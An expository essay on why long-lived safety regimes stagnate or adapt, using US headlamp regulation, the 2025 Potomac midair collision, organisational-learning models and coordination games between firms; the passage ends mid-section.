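# Stagnation and Adaptability in Long-Lived Safety Regimes and Institutions

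## What it means for a safety regime to stagnate

A safety regime consists of the aims, rules, responsible bodies and revision procedures that together control a hazard. Such regimes cover air travel, medicines, nuclear reactors, drinking water and car headlights. Each regime's founding aim was to prevent a particular harm, and many regimes have outlived the technology and evidence that shaped their first rules. A regime stagnates when its rules or practice stay the same although available evidence shows that a revision would be worthwhile. Adaptability, the opposite quality, is the capacity to tighten, relax or replace rules as evidence changes while still serving the founding aim.

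Stagnation is easy to miss because a stagnant regime may still prevent the accidents that led to its creation. The losses come from better safeguards that the rules do not permit and new dangers that they do not cover. How much this matters depends partly on how long the regime has to last. Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* argues that AI safety will be a struggle without an end date and so rests mainly on institutions. A regime would need many revisions even if, as one commenter replied, the challenge lasts a few decades at most.

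### The parts of a regime

The idea of a regime draws heavily on the study of international relations. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined regimes as principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which participants' expectations converge. On Krasner's account, a regime remains the same when governments rewrite its rules and procedures, but becomes a different one when its principles and norms change. A safety regime's founding aim belongs among its principles, and its other parts are open to revision.

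Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin (2004), in *The Government of Risk*, took the same approach to domestic hazards and found that different parts of one regime can have quite different causes. Their nine British cases included attacks by dangerous dogs and pesticide residues in drinking water. In each case they looked at how officials gather information, set standards and change people's behaviour, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). Any of these activities can stall by itself. For example, a regulator can keep writing careful standards from old measurements, or collect excellent measurements but never use them to update its standards.

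Headlamp regulation in the United States is a manageable example. Its founding aim is to prevent crashes in the dark. The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108, sets a minimum amount of light on the road ahead and a maximum in the directions where other drivers would be. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for the rule. Revisions often begin with a petition from a manufacturer. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, issues a final rule and then reviews requests to reconsider it.

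### Two kinds of error

A safety regime can err by allowing something harmful or by refusing something safe. Limits on headlamp brightness risk both errors, because drivers dazzle each other if the limit is too high and can't see a pedestrian in time if it is too low. Carmakers long dealt with this by fitting an upper and a lower beam. This solution is imperfect because most drivers use the upper beam too little, as NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2022) notes.

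With existing technology, a regulator can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, but a new safeguard can reduce both. Adaptive driving beams do this by using sensors to find other vehicles and dimming only the part of the beam that would strike them. Standard No. 108 had no provision for such a beam. Toyota's *Petition for Rulemaking to Allow Adaptive High-beam Systems into FMVSS No.108* (2013) asked the agency to add one. The agency published a proposal in October 2018 and a final rule in February 2022. By then, WhichCar reported, drivers in Australia, Europe and Japan had been using the technology for a decade.

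In this case, the regime may have erred by refusing what is safe. A regime can also stagnate by leaving a loose limit in place after evidence of harm has come in.

### A test for stagnation

It costs nothing to call a slow regulator stagnant. For the charge to be testable, four things have to hold together:

1. A revision is available, meaning that somebody has specified a rule or practice that could replace the present one.
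2. Evidence that people had at the time supports it. Hindsight does not count.
3. The expected benefit exceeds the cost, and the cost includes the work of making the change, the expense of complying with it and the chance that the new rule turns out worse.
4. Those with the power to make the revision do not make it.

The headlamp case meets the first condition from 2013 at the latest and the fourth until 2022. It meets the second fairly well, since the lamps were already in use on foreign roads and seeing further plausibly reduces crashes. The third condition is the problem, because NHTSA concluded that it could not practicably quantify the benefits and costs. It could not estimate how many crashes were relevant or how many of those the lamps would prevent. NHTSA cited an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study which found that 29 percent of road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on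 unlit roads, but alcohol and fatigue contributed to many of those deaths.

Some of the delay was also useful. The agency rejected the European road test as too subjective for an American standard, and after the 2018 proposal it ran more vehicle trials, which allowed it to simplify its own test. The regime therefore probably stagnated for part of the nine years, but nobody can say how much harm this did. Many real cases will be similarly uncertain, but the test for stagnation is still useful because it shows which evidence is missing.

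The fourth condition refers to "those with the power" because the people blocking a change need not be officials. Competitive stagnation persists because whoever adopts the better practice first loses ground to rivals, as a carmaker might by paying for a lamp that mostly benefits pedestrians. Precautionary stagnation persists because decision-makers are blamed for harms they allow but not for benefits they forgo. For example, drivers have sent the agency many complaints about glare, but the family of a pedestrian whom a better lamp would have lit up has no way of knowing that they have a reason to complain.

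### Conditions that resemble stagnation

A rule may stay unchanged because it is right. Carmakers, lamp suppliers, trade bodies and the insurance institute filed twelve petitions for reconsideration of the 2022 rule, and NHTSA denied them all in December 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (NHTSA, 2024) gives the reasons. Toyota, for example, wanted the rule to specify how testers should aim the headlamps on the test rig. NHTSA answered that the aim could not change the result, because even a badly aimed headlamp gives off more light than a taillamp, which the system has to detect anyway. If that is correct, the revision had no benefit and refusing it was not a failure. Several petitioners also asked NHTSA to align the American test with an industry practice used abroad, and that request is harder to judge. Carmakers had complained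 earlier about the cost of building separate hardware for one market, while NHTSA held that its own test, which uses a track with real curves, came closer to actual driving. Without figures for either side, an outsider cannot tell whether this refusal was justified or a second round of stagnation.

**Erosion** is a loss of protection without evidence that the hazard has shrunk or the safeguards have improved. It resembles what Krasner calls the weakening of a regime, which happens when practice becomes inconsistent with the regime's principles and rules. In one of Krasner's examples, governments weaken the regime protecting foreign envoys when they bug embassies or fail to police them properly, while still professing its principles. This is also erosion, because nothing suggests that envoys need less protection than before.

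Adaptation is harder to tell from erosion when a government openly relaxes a rule, because the parties may disagree about whether the principle has changed too. When trade rules gave poorer countries special treatment, rich countries called it a temporary departure within the regime, while speakers for the poorer ones called it a change of principle. Krasner concedes that such judgements are never easy. For safety regimes, the evidence offers a firmer test than the parties' descriptions. A relaxation is adaptation if the new rule still serves the founding aim and a smaller hazard or a better safeguard accounts for any lost protection; otherwise it is erosion.

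The new headlamp rule mostly qualifies as adaptation. It lets more light onto the road, but a track test checks that other drivers receive no more glare than from ordinary lower beams, and the agency declined to adopt the higher European maximum for upper beams. The agency also suspended most of the laboratory limits within a one-degree strip between the bright and dim parts of the beam. This loosens the rule, and it counts as adaptation only as long as the track test catches any glare that results. If the agency had instead raised the glare limit because the new lamps could not meet it, that would have been erosion, even though the same lamps would have reached the road.

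Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show capture, an investigator needs an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry pursued the shift effectively enough to have caused an appreciable part of it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced, and weak when the regulation still does some net good. The public interest is hard to define, and Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to do so is to infer it from the statutes Congress has passed. For a safety regime, this is close to asking what the regime was founded to do.

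Capture and stagnation are easily confused, as American limits on cotton dust in factories show. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, presumably because the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, the many points at which American lawmaking can stall, or broad public support for the rule would produce the same stability. They are right that an unchanged rule is weak evidence of capture, but it is also weak evidence of stagnation until somebody shows that a better rule was available. The headlamp case looks nothing like capture, since a carmaker asked for the revision and the agency took nine years over it. Capture doesn't require stagnation either, since a captured agency may revise its rules constantly, each time in the industry's favour.

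Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, gave the name **policy drift** to changes in what a policy does that occur without significant changes in its structure. Circumstances change while the text stays the same, so the policy's effects diverge from its aims. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, describe drift as one of four types of institutional change, along with displacement (new rules replace old ones), layering (new rules are added to old ones), and conversion (people put old rules to new uses). Their example of drift is Japan, where the Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there.

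Safety regimes drift as well. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, mention agencies where the number of inspectors does not grow with the population or activity they are supposed to inspect. Opponents of a policy sometimes cause drift deliberately by blocking updates, which draws less attention than repeal. Drift can also happen without anyone intending it, because lawmakers have other priorities or lack the votes.

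Drift and stagnation overlap but are not the same. Drift describes what happens to a policy's effects, while stagnation implies a judgement that a revision would have been worth its cost. A factory inspectorate whose staff falls behind is drifting. If accidents go unprevented as a result, it is also eroding, and if hiring more inspectors would be worth the cost, it is stagnating. The headlamp rule hardly drifted. Lamps built to Standard No. 108 lit the road as well in 2021 as in 2013, and only the lamps that Americans could not buy had improved. The revision was a case of layering, because the agency defined a third type of beam and left the upper and lower beams in place.

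Lock-in is a state of affairs that later decision-makers can no longer change, whereas they can end stagnation if they choose to. For example, a fisheries ministry can correct a bad quota, but it cannot bring back a species that its predecessors let fleets destroy. Mahoney and Thelen report that research suggests true lock-in is rare among institutions. They cite the British House of Lords as an institution that changed despite appearing immovable. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish it and never did, but governments of three different parties cut its powers in 1911, added life peers in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members in 1999.

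Entrenchment, which means deliberately making a rule hard to change, is weaker than lock-in, and its effects can surprise those who chose it. Franklin Roosevelt funded American pensions through workers' contributions partly to stop populists from expanding them recklessly. Decades later, the same arrangement protected the pensions from conservatives who wanted to cut them. A revision device, by contrast, is a provision that causes other rules to be reviewed or changed, such as an expiry date, a scheduled review or a trigger. Indexing a minimum wage to inflation is a simple example. Standard No. 108 had no such device for new kinds of beam, so Toyota had to ask for a change.

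### How often a rule should change

Revising safety rules takes time and resources, so it is sensible for a regime to let its rules lag somewhat behind the hazards rather than revise them constantly. A small model, with invented numbers, shows how much lag is sensible.

Suppose that a revision makes the rule fit the hazard exactly, and that the mismatch then grows by v units a year. After t years it is vt. Let the loss in any year be the square of the mismatch, on the assumption that large mismatches do disproportionate harm. Over T years the losses add up to v²T³/3. Add the cost c of one revision, divide by T, and the average yearly cost is

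c/T + v²T²/3.

As revisions become rarer, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval, T = (3c/2v²)^(1/3). With c = 50 and v = 1, T is about 4.2 years.

| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost, v = 1 | Average yearly cost, v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3 | 51.3 |
| 2.7 | 20.9 | 28.2 |
| 4.2 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| 10 | 38.3 | 138.3 |
| 20 | 135.8 | 535.8 |

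Revising every year costs nearly three times the minimum, and revising every twenty years costs more than seven times as much as the minimum. Revising a year or so earlier or later than the best interval adds little cost.

At the best interval, the yearly rate of loss just before a revision equals the average yearly cost of the whole cycle, which is 17.8 in the first case. The old rule is worth keeping as long as the loss from another year under it is less than that average. A critic who finds a mismatch of three units in this regime has found a gap but not stagnation, because the revision is not yet worth making, though a charge of stagnation would be correct after ten years.

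The model also shows how a good schedule can become a poor one without anyone changing it. If the hazard starts to change twice as fast, the best interval between revisions falls from 4.2 to about 2.7 years. A regime that keeps its old timetable then has an average yearly cost about a quarter higher than necessary. Reducing the cost of each revision, c, to an eighth halves the best interval and reduces the average yearly cost to a quarter.

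The model leaves out several complications. Hazards often change in jumps, which makes any fixed interval a poor guide. The squared loss is the same whether a rule is too strict or too lax by a given amount. Real revisions sometimes make matters worse, and frequent ones make it harder for people to plan. The cost c may also fall on different people from those who bear the loss, so a revision that is worthwhile overall can still lack a sponsor.

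The model's largest omission is that regulators cannot observe the mismatch directly. If each revision relies on evidence three years old, then with v = 1 the new rule starts out three units wrong. The average yearly cost at the 4.2-year interval rises from 17.8 to about 39, and no interval brings it below about 37. Under these assumptions, outdated evidence raises the cost more than a moderately bad revision schedule does. Headlamp regulation suggests that this problem is common. Police can test a driver for alcohol after a crash, but NHTSA points out that there is usually no way to establish how much glare was present, or whether a driver who hit something late at night was tired or unable to see it. Regulators have to infer the mismatch from accidents, complaints, experiments and petitions, and when a regime works well, they have few accidents to learn from.

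## Why success makes a safety regime slow to change

Success makes a safety regime slow to change partly because it leaves few accidents to learn from. The routines that make the regime reliable are also hard to revise, and people who work under the same rules for long enough come to share the same beliefs about the hazard. None of this requires commercial rivalry or fear of blame, so it can happen in any regime that lasts.

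### Reliability and survival

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave the best-known account of organisational rigidity in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that established organisations rarely transform themselves because those that could do so easily tend not to last. People who deal with an organisation want it to produce consistent results and to be able to explain how it did so. It can do both only if its structure stays much the same over time. It therefore writes down its routines and trains newcomers in them, and its staff come to regard them as the proper way of working. This makes the organisation dependable but also hard to change.

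Kelly and Amburgey (1991) described the theory as a chain of causes. Standardised routines make an organisation's structure easy to reproduce, which creates inertia, and inertia makes the organisation less likely to try to change its core. If it tries anyway, its risk of failure rises, because it gives up its old routines before the new ones work. Inertia also grows with age. Older firms do move into new technical areas more slowly, judging by their patents.

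Some of this rigidity is useful. Air traffic control, for example, is safer when controllers use the same phrases every day. But Hannan and Freeman argue that rigid organisations become common through selection, because flexible ones fail. If government agencies are never shut down, as people often say, this argument cannot explain why regulators are rigid.

Herbert Kaufman tested the saying in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973, a loss of about 0.3 percent a year. But comparing two dates misses every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by tracking agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 percent of them had ended. The two results are compatible because Kaufman's agencies were already established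 by 1923, while Lewis also counted young ones, but together they refute the saying.

However, they give Hannan and Freeman only limited support. Lewis found that political turnover was a main cause of termination, so even a reliable agency may close because a new president dislikes it. Closing an agency also need not change the regime much. The US Bureau of Mines lost its safety work to a new agency in 1973 and closed in 1995 (Yackee and Yackee 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*). By then, federal regulation of mine safety had long since moved to the Department of Labor, where it continued. Survival figures for agencies are therefore weak evidence about how adaptable regimes are.

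### Learning too quickly from an accepted code

Rigidity can also arise without selection among organisations, from the way people within an organisation learn from each other. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to show how.

March's organisation has 50 members and a shared code, meaning its official body of rules and beliefs. The world has 30 features, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. Members begin with random beliefs about every feature (1, −1, or 0 for no opinion), and the code begins with no opinion about anything. Two things then happen in each period:

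1. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's view with probability p₁. March calls this socialisation.
2. The code learns from the members who are right about more features than it is. If those who disagree with the code on a feature outnumber those who agree by k, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. With p₂ = 0.5 and a margin of three, the probability is 87.5 percent.

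Members and code copy each other until they agree on everything. Learning then stops, whether or not the agreed beliefs are true.

March ran each version of the simulation 80 times. The organisation ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from its members and the members learned slowly from the code. Learning quickly helped members at first, because the code is usually closer to the truth than the average member. But it also removed the dissenting opinions the code could have learned from, so the organisation settled sooner and on worse knowledge. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Most of the improvement came from the slow learners but went to the fast ones, so no member had a personal reason to learn slowly.

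Turnover can have some of the same effect. In a further version of the model, members leave at random and newcomers with random beliefs replace them. The newcomers know less than the people they replace, but what they do know is less likely to be in the code already, so a moderate amount of turnover improved the code when socialisation was fast. When socialisation was slow, turnover only did harm.

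The version of March's model most relevant to a long-lived regime is the one in which the world changes, with each feature having a 2 percent chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than guesswork. Once everyone agrees, the code's advantage over guessing shrinks by 4 percent each period (1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96), so half of it is gone after 17 periods. With 10 percent turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout. March adds that turnover helps much less if the recruits' beliefs already match the code. By that reasoning, a regulator that hires mainly from its own academy or from the industry it oversees would gain little from new staff.

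March also describes what organisation theorists call a **competency trap**, in which accurate comparisons lead people to keep an inferior method because they have had more practice with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method has a potential of 10 and its users achieve 90 percent of it, while a new one has a potential of 15 and the same people, as beginners, achieve 50 percent. In a trial, the old method scores 9 and the new one 7.5, so they keep the old one and get still better at it. With equal practice, the new method would have scored 13.5.

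A simulation can't establish that real regulators behave this way. March's model is generous to organisations in assuming that better-informed members can somehow be identified when the code is updated. It also assumes that the members and the code change only by copying one another, never through direct observation of the world. Most organisations do get corrections from outside, but a safety regime that has nearly eliminated accidents gets few, so it resembles March's organisation more closely as it becomes more successful.

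### What a clean record leaves open

US airlines went almost sixteen years without a major crash after a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. (The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 happened abroad, to foreign airlines.) That period ended on the evening of January 29, 2025, when an Army helicopter flying down the Potomac River hit a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates such accidents, described the collision in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

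A record without collisions puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If a period would bring λ collisions on average, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which is 5 percent when λ is about 3. A regulator who sees no collisions in a period can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three per period. Three years without a collision at one airport are compatible with a true rate of one a year, and even sixteen such years are compatible with one every five years or so.

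Aviation regulators have long known that having few accidents leaves them with little to learn from, so they collect data on close calls instead. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supports a programme that pools such data. Its participants grew from 42 in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on that collision. Aviation should have been the safety regime best able to make up for a lack of accidents.

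### The collision near Washington

The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet. Jets landing on runway 33 crossed the route as they descended. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the shoreline would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and that the gap was smaller farther out over the water. The route had no defined lateral boundary. To keep the aircraft apart, the tower relied mainly on visual separation, in which a controller tells a helicopter crew about a jet, and the crew confirms that it sees the jet and agrees to avoid it.

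The table combines figures from the final report and from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chairwoman Homendy's testimony presenting the report's analysis to Congress.

| Data | Period | What it contained | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between airliners and helicopters | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 events within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically, in 944,179 airline operations; 85 of them within 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically | Available to the data-pooling programme, which did not actively monitor it |
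| Automated risk reports | June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports for the area | FAA reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | Reviewers at the FAA, airlines and unions did not identify a raised collision risk |
| Helicopter altitudes on the northern part of Route 4 | January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights above the ceiling at least once | The FAA did not track this |

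The 85 closest events occurred about once in every 11,000 airline operations, or roughly twice a month, and all involved an arriving jet. The risk reports came from an automated system the FAA had built to find hazards by objective criteria. But Homendy explains that the people who reviewed its output used their own judgement and mostly checked for breaches of the rules. A close pass could be within the rules if the helicopter crew had agreed to keep clear by eye.

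One widely used indicator was reassuring. It counts how often equipment on airliners orders pilots to climb or descend to avoid an imminent collision. Near Reagan National, there were 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the equipment does not give these orders to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, because older technology would have produced too many false alarms there. Conflicts over Route 4 happened below that height, so they were not counted. The airline's rules required pilots to report such an order, so they did not have to report a conflict that produced none. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors had a similar blind spot because they concentrated on the sites that governments had declared to them.

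Some people saw the danger before the collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of the tower's controllers proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its chart specification limited hotspots to movement on the ground. Investigators found no evidence that the FAA had done the annual helicopter chart reviews that its own order required. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision and deleted that section of the route within 44 days.

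This case meets the test of stagnation more clearly than the headlamp rule does. A specific revision had been available for about eleven years and had the support of the people who knew the airspace best, but those who could have made it did not. The revision had a real drawback, because police and medical helicopters need a way through the city, but the FAA's speed in 2025 suggests that the drawback was bearable.

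The evidence available at the time is harder to judge. Several figures in the table exist only because investigators asked for them afterwards. The distance counts don't account for whether a crew was keeping visual separation, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the investigators' presentation on safety data, notes that even the first counts made after the accident conflicted with later ones. Still, anyone with a chart and some trigonometry could have worked out, without a database, that a route with a 200-foot ceiling passed within 75 feet of the glide path.

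The FAA's refusal in November 2024 is less clear-cut. The NTSB had wanted some charter and air-tour aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots the positions broadcast by other aircraft, and the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. In a simulation of the January collision, such a receiver would have first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The actual alert came about 20 seconds before. Accepting the recommendation would not have put a receiver on this jet, though, because it covered a different class of operator.

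Homendy points out that visual separation had worked so often that controllers expected it to work again, which made deviations harder to notice. An Army instructor admitted to sometimes answering a traffic advisory before seeing the aircraft, if it was far away. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster, called this pattern **normalisation of deviance**, in which people depart a little from the standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. This erosion took place while the route itself stagnated. Controllers also fell into a competency trap, becoming so good at what they called "making it work" that the arrangement seemed better than it was.

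But there were other causes. The tower was under pressure to land more aircraft than it could comfortably handle, some staff feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, and the Army and the airlines each saw only part of the data. A single accident is also not a fair sample, because nobody investigates the airports where managers accepted the controllers' proposal and no accident followed. Still, the collision shows that a regime can collect reports of many close calls without learning from them. More alarms would not necessarily have helped, since by one estimate 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts that American controllers receive are false or useless.

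### Interests and procedures that accumulate

In Washington, investigators documented obstacles mostly inside the FAA. The economist Mancur Olson looked for obstacles outside government in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He observed that a small group with a large stake in a policy can organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a small stake. Such groups form slowly and seldom disband, so a stable society has more of them every decade. Each defends what it gains from existing arrangements, and together they slow the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to better uses. Olson's leading examples were West Germany and Japan. Dictatorship, defeat and occupation had destroyed many of their interest groups, and after 1945 both countries grew much faster than Britain, whose groups had survived.

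Countries that rebuild after a war tend to grow quickly anyway, so Olson's examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Olson also made an exception for organisations that represent a large part of society, such as a national union federation. These organisations bear much of the cost of any inefficiency they cause, so they have a reason to avoid it.

Olson's mechanism plausibly applies to safety regimes, though it has been poorly tested on them, because a rule creates groups with an interest in keeping it. Firms that have paid to comply may prefer that newcomers pay as well, as Viscusi suspected in the cotton dust case. Laboratories, consultants and compliance staff also come to depend on the existing rule. But organised interests sometimes demand revision, as Toyota did over headlamps. At Reagan National, airlines and helicopter operators both had a stake in the existing traffic pattern,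 but the NTSB did not find that they had blocked the controllers' proposals.

Procedures also accumulate. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that American rulemaking had become more rigid since the second half of the 1970s. Courts, presidents and Congress had each added demands for analysis and justification to the usual process of proposal and comment, so agencies took years over a rule, abandoned it or looked for ways around the process. The same process normally applies to amending or repealing a rule, so if McGarity is right, the added demands make existing rules harder to change, whether or not they are good.

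Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Department of the Interior, whose agencies manage public land, parks and wildlife. They compared the rules it proposed from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990. The department completed nearly 89 percent of its proposals in the earlier period and nearly 88 percent in the later one, but it became slower. Before 1976 it finished about 80 percent of its successful proposals within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. Afterwards those shares fell to about 40 and 65 percent, and it took about two years to finish 90 percent. Yackee and Yackee did not think this amounted to paralysis, partly because McGarity had described one to two years as usual for the Federal Trade Commission's first general rules in the 1960s. Their earlier study of non-routine rules from every federal agency, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012),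 also cast doubt on the thesis. Jordan (2000) had already argued that review by the courts hinders agencies less than critics claim and can improve their reasoning.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, made three objections:

- **The clock starts too late.** A study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency found that an average of four years passed before the proposal and only a year and a half after it.
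- **Most rules are uncontroversial.** Ossification affects the roughly one hundred rules a year with large economic stakes, and an average over thousands of minor ones will hide it.
- **The dividing year is wrong.** Courts were already imposing heavy demands in the 1960s, and the Supreme Court relaxed some of them in 1973 and 1978.

The objection about when to start the clock is convincing. In the headlamp case, about five years passed between Toyota's petition and the proposal, and a little over three between the proposal and the final rule, so a count from the proposal would miss more than half of the delay. The Interior Department's own figures also give some support to the point about high stakes. After 1974, its wildlife service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of those under the Endangered Species Act, which are more contentious and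 need more science. Pierce concedes, though, that nobody had systematically measured a large sample of high-stakes rules, so the strong version of the thesis was untested too. The objection about dates applies to McGarity too, since he placed the change in the later 1970s.

Stagnation depends less on how many new rules agencies issue, or how quickly, than on whether they reopen old ones when the evidence changes. Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, judged that three decades of better information had so far influenced American environmental policy only to a limited extent. That is a broad impression, and agencies do amend many rules, often at the request of the firms they regulate.

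How often an agency revises its rules may depend more on what prompts it to act than on how long the procedure takes. Yackee and Yackee found that the output of Interior Department agencies tended to rise and fall with their budgets and with congressional attention. The Bureau of Mines typically proposed three or four rules a year until an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners in 1968. Congress passed a new safety law the next year, and the Bureau proposed 11 rules in 1970, 21 in 1971 and 12 in 1972, although the procedure had not become any easier. When a regime prevents such disasters, legislators have less reason to tell it to revise its rules.

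## Stagnation caused by competitive pressure

Firms sometimes know of a safer practice, can afford it, and still keep the old one because their rivals do. Age and past success have little to do with this, so competitive stagnation can set in even in a young industry whose managers all want to change. The argument for expecting it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A better practice costs the first firm to adopt it.
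2. That firm bears the cost alone, while others share the benefit.
3. Nobody can move every firm at once.
4. Therefore every firm stays where it is.

### Testing the premises

The best support for the first premise comes from the economics of technical standards. Many products are worth more to a user when other people use compatible ones. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) showed that if many people already use the old standard and the change has to be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility. The paper called the result excess inertia. The same conditions can also produce excess momentum, in which an industry drops the old standard too readily and strands the people who still use it. Many safety practices, however, don't involve compatibility. A factory that inspects its welds twice has to pay for the extra inspector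 whatever its competitors do. Their behaviour matters only because the factory can pass the cost on to customers more easily when every competitor has the same cost.

The second premise fails when the customer gets the benefit and can see it. Toyota spent years asking for permission to sell a better headlamp in the United States, presumably because it expected drivers to pay for seeing farther. It is much more plausible when the benefit goes to strangers, or when buyers can't tell whether they are getting it, as with airline passengers, few of whom know how many sensors feed an aircraft's flight computer.

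Taken literally, the third premise is usually false. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) describes four ways an industry can arrive at compatible products: firms adopt a standard one by one, negotiate in a standards body, follow a leader, or use converters that let old and new products work together. A safety regime usually also has a regulator, who can set a date for everyone to switch. The argument therefore needs a weaker premise, that those who could move everyone do not. This premise needs its own explanation, and one possibility is that regulators have national powers while the firms compete worldwide.

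### Two firms and two standards

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on how much a firm gains by staying behind. In an earlier paper, *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner found that an industry can get stuck on an inferior standard even when every firm would prefer the better one, but only if the firms are unsure of each other's preferences.

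A small example with invented payoffs shows why. Two firms each choose between an old standard and a new one. The table gives one firm's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| This firm's choice | Other firm keeps the old standard | Other firm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old standard | 5 | 6 |
| Move to the new standard | 1 | 7 |

Let p be the probability that the other firm moves. Moving then brings 7p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 6p on average, and staying brings 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p. Moving is at least as good when 1 + 6p ≥ 5 + p, which means p ≥ 0.8. A manager who is 75 percent sure that the other firm will move should therefore stay, even though each firm would get 7 if both moved and only 5 if both stayed.

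This problem is fairly easy to solve. If one firm publicly moves first, the other gets 7 by following and only 6 by staying, so it follows. If the first firm knows the other's payoffs, it can predict this and move safely. The problem is harder with more firms. Suppose a firm has nine rivals that decide independently, and it gets 7 from moving only if all of them move too. Each rival must then be about 98 percent likely to move for there to be an 80 percent chance that all nine do.

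Now suppose that a firm which stays while the other moves gets 8 instead of 6, perhaps because it can undercut a competitor with higher costs. Staying then brings 8p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 3p, which is more than moving brings for any value of p. Even a firm that is certain the other will move does better by staying, with 8 instead of 7. Both therefore stay and get 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Assurances don't solve it, because each firm would break a promise to move if it could do so without penalty.

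A regulator could fine firms that stay on the old standard. With a fine of f, moving to the new standard is worthwhile for a firm when p ≥ (4 − f)/3, where p is the probability it assigns to its rival moving too. A fine below 1 is never enough, a fine of exactly 1 is enough only if the firm is certain its rival will move, and a fine of 4 is enough whatever the firm believes. Rivals who deal with each other for years can sometimes enforce the new standard themselves by returning to the old one when somebody cheats, but that threat is weak once everyone has paid for new equipment.

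The two versions call for different remedies. When a firm that stays gets 6, a joint deadline or a standards body may be enough, and a regulator who spends ten years writing an enforceable rule wastes most of that time. When it gets 8, the same approach produces a voluntary code that firms sign and then ignore, so the regime needs inspections, and penalties larger than the gain from cheating. The same question applies to AI companies whose safety promises are conditional on what their rivals do.

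Neither version covers the case where most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. Two firms on the new standard might then get only 4 each, so both would prefer the old standard, and better coordination would only help them keep it.

### Starved improvement and drifting practice

The example treats adoption as a single decision, but most firms decide every week how much time to spend improving how they work. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why firms so often fail to benefit from improvement methods known to work. They argue that a manager who has fallen behind can raise output immediately by taking people off training, maintenance and process improvement, while the harm from doing so comes later.

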